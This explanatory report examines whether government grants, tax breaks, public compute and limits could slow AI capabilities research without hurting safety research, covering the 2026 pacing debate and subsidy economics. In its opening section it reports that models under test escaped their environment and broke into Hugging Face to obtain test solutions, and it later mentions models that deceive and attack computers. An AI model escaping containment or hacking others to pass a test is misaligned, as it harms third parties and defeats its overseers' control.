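# Can government policy slow AI capabilities research without harming safety? Subsidies, taxes and limits on development

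## What does it mean to slow capabilities research without slowing safety research?

Governments affect how fast artificial intelligence (AI) develops by funding university research, giving tax relief to companies that do research, buying computers for scientists to share, and writing rules that developers must follow. Since 2022 a growing number of people, including the heads of some AI companies, have argued that AI systems are improving too fast for safety research to keep up. Whether a government could slow capabilities research without harming safety research depends on how far the two can be separated.

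Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by training a larger model (a model is the trained program at the core of an AI system). Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing, safeguards, alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model). An interpretability researcher might trace what happens inside a model when it gives a false answer. The blogger Scott Alexander, in an essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes capabilities work as researching bigger and better AI, and safety work as preventing AI from becoming dangerous.

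A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI. Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres and power) used to train, study and run models. Inference is the running of a trained model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. A policy can cap training without restricting inference.

Some work is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. CyberGym and ExploitGym test whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, can find and exploit flaws in real software. The computer scientist Dawn Song cites them as evidence that such agents could enable large-scale cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The tests are meant for safety research, but a developer can also train a model to score higher on them, and they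 then serve capabilities research. Running them also carries risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with ExploitGym had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find solutions to the test.

### Three aims and one ratio

People who want to "slow AI" may want to slow all AI research, as would happen if the whole field lost its funding, or only capabilities research. Others want to speed up safety research without slowing capabilities research, an idea that often comes up in the same discussions.

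A calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once capabilities have advanced by 4 units, capabilities advance by 2 units a year, and safety researchers complete 1 unit of useful work a year.

| Policy | Capabilities per year | Safety work per year | Years until the danger level | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
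| All research at half speed | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Capabilities research at half speed | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety research at double speed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Halving the pace of both capabilities and safety research delays the danger level by two years but doesn't increase the amount of safety research completed by then. The delay may still be worthwhile, since legislators and security teams can use the time. If a policy multiplies the pace of capabilities research by *a* and the pace of safety research by *b*, it multiplies the safety work completed by the danger level by *b*/*a*. A policy can therefore slow safety research and still increase this total, provided it slows capabilities research more. For example, cutting the pace of capabilities research by half and safety research by a fifth gives 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 times as much safety work as before. This calculation assumes that a unit of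 safety work is worth the same whenever it is done, which is disputable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls changing this ratio differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the speed of everything. He also described the resistance that a government should expect. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) quotes a passage from his book *Superintelligence* in which a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a field because of what it may lead to. Scientists protest that the cut is futile because if a technology is feasible, somebody will build it anyway. Bostrom apparently rejects that argument. Even someone who accepts it can care about the order in which technologies arrive, because a safeguard is more useful if it arrives before the danger than after it.

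A government that wants to change the ratio has five main kinds of lever:

- Grants pay for particular projects, so a government can favour or drop a subject by name.
- Tax treatment, such as a credit for research spending, lowers the cost of research for every company that qualifies.
- Public compute gives researchers free or cheap time on chips that the state provides.
- Taxes, for example on the compute that goes into training, make the work dearer.
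- Direct limits forbid an activity, cap it, or allow it only after tests.

Grants, tax credits and public compute all subsidize research. A government can use them to slow research only by taking them away, which affects just the research that depended on them.

### From a neglected idea to a presidential rebuff

In Grace's experience, people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored the option of actively slowing it down. Shortly before her essay, Alexander had tried to explain why. He compared AI to a world in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. People worried about safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading labs. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt those most capable of shame and let competitors who cared less take the lead. He asked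 whether readers would prefer that OpenAI reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he granted that a gap of thirty years might change the answer.

He also thought safety researchers had a lot to lose. The labs paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and new safety researchers had to come from a profession that generally likes AI research. He judged the case for turning against the labs "pretty slim".

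Grace, who works on the research project AI Impacts, published her reply in December 2022. She went through the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI, beginning with the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. She wrote that societies often do, and her examples include human cloning, nuclear energy and vaccines against strep A. The US drug regulator banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. These examples show that societies can hold back a technology, but not that they were wise to do so, and the vaccine ban looks like a serious mistake.

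Grace used a simple game to examine the race between countries or companies. Each of two players chooses whether to build. Building uses up 1 point, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, so each player does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything, which she counted as a loss of 10 points each. If the rival holds back, building now brings −1 on average and holding back brings 0. If the rival builds, building brings −6 on average and holding back brings −10. Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can last if each trusts the other to keep to it. With these payoffs, the game becomes an ordinary arms race again if the chance of ruin is below 45%, and above 90% neither player gains by building, whatever the other does. Grace stressed that the payoffs are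 arbitrary. Her point was that people who say "race" have usually assumed the first game without checking which one they are in.

Grace also responded to the worry that regulators understand too little about AI. She argued that slowing a broad area of activity doesn't require much understanding, since rules made in ignorance do it all the time. That may well be true of AI research as a whole, but it is much less reassuring for anyone who wants to slow only capabilities research, because a clumsy rule can restrict safety researchers too. Grace noted that speeding up a specific thing might require understanding it.

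She left open whether fast progress might be better for safety, since it could make advances smoother and less surprising. And if safety research works best on advanced models, a lab with a limited lead should save that lead to slow down later. She thought these arguments could "go either way", but tentatively guessed that some attempt to slow AI was worthwhile.

Three months later the idea reached a much wider public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market, so the letter targeted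 only a narrow part of capabilities research. No such pause followed. The institute later went further and called for a moratorium on superintelligence, which drew over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that their employers might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI above a given capability level is developed. They wrote that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted the signatures on the first day and pointed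 out that the signatories were asking only for the means to slow down, not yet for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adapts.

The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

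Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also signed the letter, and on 12 September he went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities now, for two reasons. First, he believed that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same, had begun across the industry. Second, he feared that a more capable group of agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack on a catastrophic scale within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators. Pacing, he added, would give companies time to align and safeguard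 their models without halting training.

Amodei thought that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now, he argued, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety work is worth more when it comes late, and the equal units in the table above are wrong. But next year's models will presumably be better to study than this year's, so he has to say when models are good enough. He thinks they already are, because current models can act as agents, deceive and attack computers, which those of 2023 could not do to any great extent.

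Several competitors agreed with Amodei. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "the direction is correct" (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought the plan fell far short. He told The Indian Express, in *The AI safety debate*, that he wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared Amodei's worry about a commercial race but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially if led by a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

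President Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", that the government already had great power over the companies, and that whoever wins AI wins (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and suspected "a Trojan horse" (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that China would overtake a country that stopped, and presidential adviser David Sacks told the labs to "go ahead" and slow down if their models frightened them, since they needed nobody's permission (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). China's foreign ministry accused the Americans of fear-mongering.

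Sacks is right that any single lab can delay its own models whenever it likes, but he did not answer the employees' argument that a lab that does so alone loses ground to the others. Amodei had also written that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Several proposals were before Congress that autumn, and in November Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

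### What a yes would require

Whether policy can slow capabilities research without harming safety depends on two conditions, which are separate from the arguments about China and companies' motives that made up much of the political quarrel. The first is that the policy must actually slow capabilities. If companies replace a lost grant with their own revenue, or if the work moves abroad, *a* stays close to 1 and nobody gains extra time.

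The other condition is that safety research must gain more than it loses. Safety researchers gain time, but they may lose money, compute and the access to new models that Alexander wanted to protect. The balance also depends on capability spillovers, which are advances in capabilities that safety research produces as a by-product, and on overhang, which is unused compute or knowledge that builds up during a slowdown and allows faster progress afterwards.

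## How much of AI research does government pay for?

In the United States, direct federal spending on AI research is a tiny fraction of what companies spend. Most of the federal money goes to universities, medical researchers and national laboratories. Frontier labs gain more from the tax code than from direct federal spending.

### The federal research budget

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly report to Congress, gives the fullest official count of government spending on AI research. Programmes mainly about AI received an estimated $2.36 billion in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. Programmes with another main subject, such as data analysis or supercomputing, spent a further $1.83 billion on work related to AI. The total was $4.2 billion, up from $3.9 billion in 2024. For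 2026 the president asked Congress for just over $2.8 billion.

| Agency | 2025, estimated ($ million) | 2026, requested ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 890 | 517 |
| Department of War, including its research agency DARPA | 855 | 636 |
| Department of Energy, including its nuclear weapons agency | 646 | 531 |
| All others | 536 | 391 |
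| Total (rounded) | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The biggest funder is the medical research agency. Much of its money presumably pays for using AI in medicine, which does little to make frontier models more capable. The count also does not separate capabilities research from safety research. The National Science and Technology Council lists work on learning, planning and reasoning under the same budget heading as AI security and methods of evaluation, so cutting the whole heading would cut some of both kinds of research.

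AI accounts for about 2% of federal research spending, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts at $192.2 billion for 2025.

The figures for 2026 are requests, which Congress often ignores. According to the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the president asked for $3.9 billion for the whole agency in 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. For 2027 the agency is requesting $655 million for AI, 32% less than the $965 million it counts for 2025, a figure slightly higher than the one in the table. The rest of its research would be cut more deeply, since its regular budget would fall by 55%. The agency expects that it could then fund 7% of the research proposals it receives, down from 18%. These cuts are not an attempt to slow AI, and the same administration says it wants American dominance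 in the field. A later section covers how such cuts affect research.

The administration's flagship programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). This figure is hard to compare with a yearly budget. Skinner (2026) reports that the Department of Energy alone announced 278 awards "sharing up to $5 billion", so the total could be lower. Earlier funding rounds were much smaller. FedScoop reports $320 million in December 2025 and a call for proposals worth about $293 million in 2026.

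Much of the money isn't new either. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, traced most of the Department of Energy's Genesis funding to the department's regular budget, including projects that its Office of Science was already paying for. The 2025 tax act added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. The department has also asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new AI and quantum office, which would support several AI supercomputers and received nothing in 2026. According to the IFP, the House has signalled that it won't agree, and the Senate hadn't decided when the institute wrote. The president proposed cutting the Office of Science from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, but the House bill would raise its funding to $8.53 billion, according to the House Science Committee.

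Public compute is smaller still. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers and data, began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making it permanent, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) received $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for the operations centre that will run it. That money pays for running the programme, and much of the compute comes from elsewhere. *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, published by the NSF, mentions more than 25 private-sector partners. GovExec names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among them, so a frontier lab is helping to supply the subsidy. The NSF and the chip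 designer NVIDIA also both fund a project to build open AI models for science, led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, with the NSF contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million.

Other governments spend amounts of the same order of magnitude. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes, on top of what member states spend. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2019 that China's public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars a year, far below the tens of billions that some reports had claimed. That estimate is old, and China has since created large state investment funds for AI. But these funds buy shares in companies, so their totals aren't comparable with research grants.

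### The comparison with private spending

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. For 2026, they planned to spend up to about $725 billion, according to a spring estimate in Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. By the end of October, the companies' guidance came to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon alone planned $220 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes the 2026 total as nearly three times the 2024 level.

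In the third quarter of 2026 they spent more than $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate they spend as much in two days as the federal government spent on AI research in all of 2025.

The comparison overstates how much research the companies pay for, because most capital spending isn't research. It buys things that last, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* says that most of the 2026 total goes to AI, but this includes chips used to answer customers' questions, rank Facebook posts and choose advertisements. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent chips to other companies. Part of the increase in spending comes from a shortage that has made memory chips much more expensive.

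The four companies don't publish the share of their investment that serves research, and the same chip can train a model one month and run it the next. The federal AI research budget of $4.2 billion equals about 0.6% of the companies' $725 billion investment. If research uses more than that share of the new equipment, the companies' investment in research equipment alone exceeds the whole federal budget for AI research.

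Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research, including training, and about $2 billion to inference. If that is right, one lab's research compute cost more than all federal AI research that year. Company accounts also suggest that private spending is high. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion of research and development costs for 2024 and Meta reported $43.9 billion, although these totals include work on other products, from phones to virtual-reality headsets.

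Spending figures don't capture everything that public research contributes. The National Science Foundation credits its long support for AI research with "setting the stage for today's AI revolution", and it helps pay to train graduate students, some of whom later work at the labs. Withdrawing grants might therefore eventually slow capabilities research by reducing the supply of researchers and ideas. But that could take a decade, and people who want to pace AI are worried about the next few years.

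### How the tax code supports the labs

The federal government taxes company profits at 21%. A company deducts its costs from its taxable profit, so each dollar it deducts saves 21 cents in tax. The value of that saving depends heavily on when the company may deduct the cost.

Until 2022, American companies could deduct research costs in the year they paid them. A 2017 tax law then required them to spread domestic research costs over five years and foreign research costs over fifteen. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with the 2025 tax year, but kept the fifteen-year schedule for foreign research. The tax code treats software development as research, so these rules cover much of what a frontier lab does.

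Suppose a profitable lab spends $1 billion on research. It eventually saves $210 million in tax under either rule, but under the immediate deduction it gets the whole sum in the first year. The five-year rule assumes that the spending happens in the middle of the year, so the company deducts 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four, and the last 10% in the sixth. Money that arrives later is worth less. If the lab discounts future money at 8% a year, the present value of the delayed savings is

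210 × (0.1 + 0.2/1.08 + 0.2/1.08² + 0.2/1.08³ + 0.2/1.08⁴ + 0.1/1.08⁵) = 174

in millions of dollars. Deducting everything at once is therefore worth $36 million more, or 3.6% of the research cost. With a discount rate of 4% the gain is $19 million, and with 12% it is $50 million.

The effect on cash is much larger than the effect on present value. In the first year, the lab saves $210 million if it can deduct its research spending immediately and $21 million under the five-year rule. If a company's research budget never changes, this difference fades after a few years, because the delayed deductions from earlier years add up to a full year's spending. A fast-growing company never catches up; if its research spending doubles every year, the five-year rule lets it deduct only about 29% of its current spending.

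The five-year rule can make a company pay tax even when it is losing money. A new lab with $10 billion of revenue, $12 billion of research costs and no other income or costs would lose $2 billion. If it could deduct all its research costs immediately, it would owe no tax. If it could deduct only a tenth of them in the first year, it would have a taxable profit of $8.8 billion and owe $1.85 billion. It would get the money back through later deductions if it became profitable, but until then it would have to borrow more or do less research.

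Whether the immediate deduction counts as a subsidy is debatable. Companies deduct ordinary wages at once, and a researcher's salary is a wage. But research produces knowledge that remains useful for years, and tax systems normally spread the cost of lasting assets over their lives. The label hardly matters to a government looking for policy tools, since changing the rule changes the cost of research either way.

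The research tax credit is a more obvious subsidy, because it comes on top of the deduction. It directly reduces the tax a company owes. Under the most widely used formula, the credit equals 14% of the company's qualifying research costs above half its average annual qualifying costs for the previous three years. Qualifying costs include researchers' wages and, importantly for AI, rent for computers used in research, but not chips the company buys.

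A lab that spends $1 billion every year receives 14% of $500 million, or $70 million. It can't claim both the full credit and the full deduction on the same dollars, which reduces the gain to about $55 million. A lab that has doubled its spending every year to reach $1 billion averaged only $292 million over the previous three years, so its credit is worth about $94 million after the same adjustment. The formula rewards the rapid growth that worries people who want to slow capabilities research. A lab without profits can't use the credit immediately, apart from a small allowance for start-ups, but it can save it for up to twenty years.

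Companies normally deduct the cost of computers over five years, with larger deductions at the start. The 2025 act made permanent a separate rule that lets them deduct the full cost of most equipment, including chips and servers but not ordinary buildings, in the year they put it to use. Calculated as before, with an 8% discount rate, the faster deduction is worth $26 million for every $1 billion of chips. Owners of about $160 billion of eligible chips and servers would therefore gain as much as the whole federal AI research budget for 2025. That $160 billion is less than a quarter of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Equipment used mainly abroad doesn't qualify.

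These rules apply to every industry. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in 2025 that restoring the research deduction would cost about $141 billion over ten years, and the equipment rule about $363 billion.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it expected to pay significantly less federal tax in cash that year and afterwards because of the act. In the same results, it took a $15.9 billion charge because it expected a separate minimum tax to stop it from using some tax savings already on its books. That tax requires corporations with average profits above $1 billion to pay at least 15% of the profits they report to shareholders. The largest companies may therefore gain less than the examples suggest.

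At least 36 states also subsidise data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax, according to a 2025 count by Good Jobs First, a group that monitors subsidies to business. Sales tax applies to the whole price, so an exemption is worth more than a faster deduction. At a rate of 6%, the exemption saves a company $60 million on $1 billion of chips, or $47 million after allowing for the federal deduction it could have claimed for the sales tax. If a single state ended its exemption, the next data centre would probably be built elsewhere. Congress could tax the same equipment, but that would be a tax on compute rather than the removal of a subsidy.

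The government also pays companies to make chips in the United States. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip plants and created a tax credit for building them, which the 2025 act raised from 25% to 35% of the investment. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips, won a $6.6 billion grant for its plants in Arizona. These subsidies mainly affect where companies build factories. If the subsidies ended, labs would keep the chips they already own, and TSMC could keep making new ones in Taiwan.

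### Which cuts would a frontier lab notice?

| Tax break | What it applies to | Approximate gain per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deduction of research costs | Salaries, rented compute and other costs of domestic research | $36 million |
| Research credit | Researchers' wages and compute rented for research | $55–94 million |
| Immediate deduction of equipment | Chips and servers used in the United States | $26 million |
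| State sales-tax exemption, at 6% | Data-centre equipment | $47 million |

A profitable lab that lost both research tax breaks would pay about 9% to 13% more for its research. Losing the two equipment tax breaks would raise the cost of its chips by about 7%. A lab growing fast on borrowed money would notice the loss of the immediate deduction most, because of the cash it would suddenly owe. But the four big companies increased their capital spending by more than 75% in a single year, partly to cover higher component prices. Companies that accept such increases may not cut research much if it costs a tenth more. The next section covers how strongly firms respond to changes of this size.

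Universities, by contrast, generally pay no income tax, so deductions and credits are worth nothing to them. They depend on grants and on programmes such as NAIRR. The average NSF research grant was $192,400 a year in 2025. Cutting these grants would not affect a frontier lab's budget, but academic safety researchers could lose their salaries and their access to compute. The grants that the NSF has terminated since April 2025 include some for detecting deepfakes, according to GovExec. Deepfake detection is safety research by most definitions.

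A government can therefore target companies and spare universities by cutting tax breaks instead of grants. Sparing the companies' safety teams is harder, because the deduction for a researcher's salary is the same whether she is making a model more capable or checking whether it deceives its users. Congress could keep the tax breaks only for safety research, but the tax authorities would have to decide which projects qualify, and every lab would have a reason to describe its work as safety research.

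## Do research subsidies produce more research?

Most studies find that companies and universities do more research when a government pays part of the cost. The effect is largest for small firms that are short of cash. It is weaker when researchers or chips are scarce, because much of the money then goes to higher salaries and prices. Frontier labs can raise a lot of money and compete for scarce researchers and chips, so ending their subsidies would probably slow them only a little.

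### Why governments subsidize research

A company that discovers something useful rarely keeps all the benefit, because competitors read its papers, study its products and hire its staff. Economists call the benefits to others knowledge spillovers. Suppose a training method would cost a lab $100 million to develop, earn it $80 million and save its rivals $200 million. The lab would turn the project down, even though the total benefit is far above the cost. With a subsidy of $25 million, the project would be profitable and the lab would take it on.

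*A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites an estimate, based on three decades of data from American firms, that research returns about 60% to society and about 15% to the firm that pays for it. The paper also describes a case in which companies do too much research. A drug company may spend billions on a medicine barely better than a rival's and capture nearly the whole market, with little gain for patients. Some of the competition between AI labs may be like this. The estimate also treats faster progress as a benefit. Anyone who thinks capabilities research is dangerous would subtract the risk that labs impose on everyone else from the return to society.

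A subsidy also pays for research that would have happened anyway. A firm might have four possible projects that cost $100 million each, and expect them to bring in $130 million, $110 million, $95 million and $80 million. Without help, it does the first two. If the government pays 10% of the cost, each project costs the firm $90 million and the third becomes worthwhile. The government spends $30 million, of which $20 million goes to projects the firm had already planned. The research that a subsidy causes is called its additionality, which here is the third project. If the firm had expected only $85 million from that project, it would have taken $20 million and changed nothing. The American research credit is meant to avoid this by paying only for spending above a base, but the base is so low that much planned research still qualifies.

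Public money can also replace private money, which economists call crowding out. A firm may use a grant for a project it would have funded anyway and give the savings to shareholders. Or a grant to a competitor may make the firm's own research less profitable. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public research produces ideas that companies then spend their own money to develop.

### Who ends up with the money

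Frontier AI research needs people, chips and electricity. If the supply of these can't grow, subsidized buyers bid up prices and the sellers collect the subsidy. In an extreme example from Bloom and colleagues, scientists do all the research and their number is fixed, so a subsidy raises their pay and produces no extra research.

How far a real market falls short of this extreme depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity, *d*, is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. The supply elasticity, *s*, is the percentage by which sellers offer more when they receive 1% more. A subsidy of *t* percent opens a gap of that size between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. If the quantity rises by *q* percent, the buyers' price must have fallen by *q*/*d* percent and the sellers' price must have risen by *q*/*s* percent. Together these make up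 the gap, so *q*/*d* + *q*/*s* = *t*, and therefore

*q* = *t* × *ds*/(*d* + *s*)

This approximation works for small subsidies. The table applies it to a subsidy of 10% with a demand elasticity of 1.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in quantity | Rise in what sellers receive | Fall in what buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% | 8% |

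If the supply elasticity of researchers is 0.25, the government spends about 10% of their total pay to get 2% more of them, or $5 for every $1 of extra research. If the elasticity is 4, it spends $1.25. Buyers who don't respond to price weaken a subsidy as much as inelastic supply does. A lab that will train its next model at almost any price has a low elasticity of demand, *d*. If *d* is 0.2, a 10% subsidy raises the lab's purchases by less than 2%, however plentiful the supply.

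The supply of researchers seems to respond very little. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, combined American patent records from 1970 to 2019 with share prices to estimate each patent's value. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by only 0.14%. The response was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% afterwards. The value of a patent isn't a salary, and the data end before the current AI boom, so 0.14 is only a rough guide to *s*. AI labs can also recruit physicists, mathematicians and software engineers, so the supply of AI researchers may be more elastic than the supply in other fields.

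The elasticity also depends on who gets the subsidy. One lab can hire quickly by outbidding the others, but the labs can't all do this at once. Similarly, an American subsidy may increase research in the United States by attracting researchers and chips from abroad, while barely changing the world total.

Chip supply can't grow quickly because a new plant takes years to build. A subsidy for buying chips would therefore mostly benefit chip makers at first, and lead to more chips later. Electricity can be an even harder limit. A data centre may wait years for a grid connection, and cheaper power doesn't shorten the wait.

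The same formula can estimate the effect of removing subsidies. Losing both research tax breaks would raise a profitable lab's research costs by about 9% to 13% (see the previous section). With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.14, the amount of research would fall by 1% to 2%, and researchers would bear most of the loss through lower pay. With a supply elasticity of 4, it would fall by 7% to 10%. The smaller drop is more plausible if every industry loses the tax breaks, because researchers would then have few better-paid jobs to move to. If Congress withdrew them from AI companies alone, researchers could move to other industries, and AI research would shrink more.

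### Firms that are short of cash respond most

Some of the best evidence on tax breaks comes from Britain. In 2008 the government raised the size limit for its more generous research tax relief from €43 million of assets to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared firms just below the new limit with firms just above it. A company with €85 million of assets should otherwise be much like one with €87 million, so a difference in their research probably comes from the tax relief. The firms that qualified did more research and obtained more patents, and the effects lasted up to seven years. An earlier version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), estimated that a 1% fall in the cost of research led these firms to do about 2.6% more of it, and that British business research would have been about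 10% lower from 2006 to 2011 without the scheme.

Economists have long worried that companies relabel existing work as research to claim such relief, as the American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023) explains. The British patents ease this worry, since a firm can rename a project more easily than it can invent something. But Bloom and colleagues cite a study that found a lot of relabelling after a change in Chinese tax rules. From the whole literature, they conclude that a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research increases research by at least 10% in the long run.

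The British response was much larger than that, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the difference to firms that had trouble raising money. Extra cash may let such a firm start good projects it couldn't otherwise afford, while a firm with plenty of cash has already started the projects it thinks worthwhile.

Small American energy companies show the same pattern. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared companies ranked just high enough to win a Department of Energy grant with those that narrowly missed out. An early award, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital. Her 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, reported a rise from 10% to 19%. The awards also led to more patents and revenue, especially for companies short of funds.

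The programme's larger awards, of about $1 million, did much less. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a review of her own research published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that these awards had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents. Almost 40% of the early winners never applied for them, and companies with venture capital were especially unlikely to apply. Among larger firms that won many awards, the grants seemed to crowd out private investment. The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle* had earlier criticized the same family of programmes because they might pay for "projects that need no subsidy". Howell's results support that criticism for the repeat winners, but not for the young companies.

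Howell and her colleagues also studied tax credits that American states offer to angel investors, who put their own money into start-ups. The credits increased the number of these investments by about 18% but didn't lead to more high-tech companies or jobs. One reason was that investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway. Another was that professional start-up investors hope for a rare, enormous success, which makes a tax saving look trivial.

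Investors in frontier labs probably think much the same way. None of these studies covers a company able to raise tens of billions of dollars, but their results suggest that such a company would respond less than a small manufacturer or an energy start-up. But if investors lost confidence in AI, a lab that could no longer borrow easily would be short of cash too, and losing a tax break might force it to cancel projects.

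### Public research can add to private research

Grants to universities affect companies indirectly, through the ideas that researchers publish. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. By luck, some research areas have more applications just above the cutoff than others and get more money than expected. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate the effect of the funding in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019). An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. To check whether the funding displaced private research, they also counted patents on related subjects that didn't cite the funded research, and the total still rose. According to the NBER's summary of the study, the extra patents were worth roughly $14 million to $30 million.

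Defence research seems to attract private money as well. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied industries in many rich countries and firms in France. They relied on changes in defence budgets, which often have political causes unrelated to how promising an industry's technology is. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6%. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries. The additional research made companies more productive, so the money can't all have gone into higher pay.

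These percentages would be misleading if applied to AI. Ten per cent of the federal AI research budget is about $420 million. If companies spent $100 billion a year on AI research, the estimate would imply that this $420 million attracts another $5 billion to $6 billion from them, which is hard to believe. An industry that gets so little of its research money from government will probably respond less to a change in government funding.

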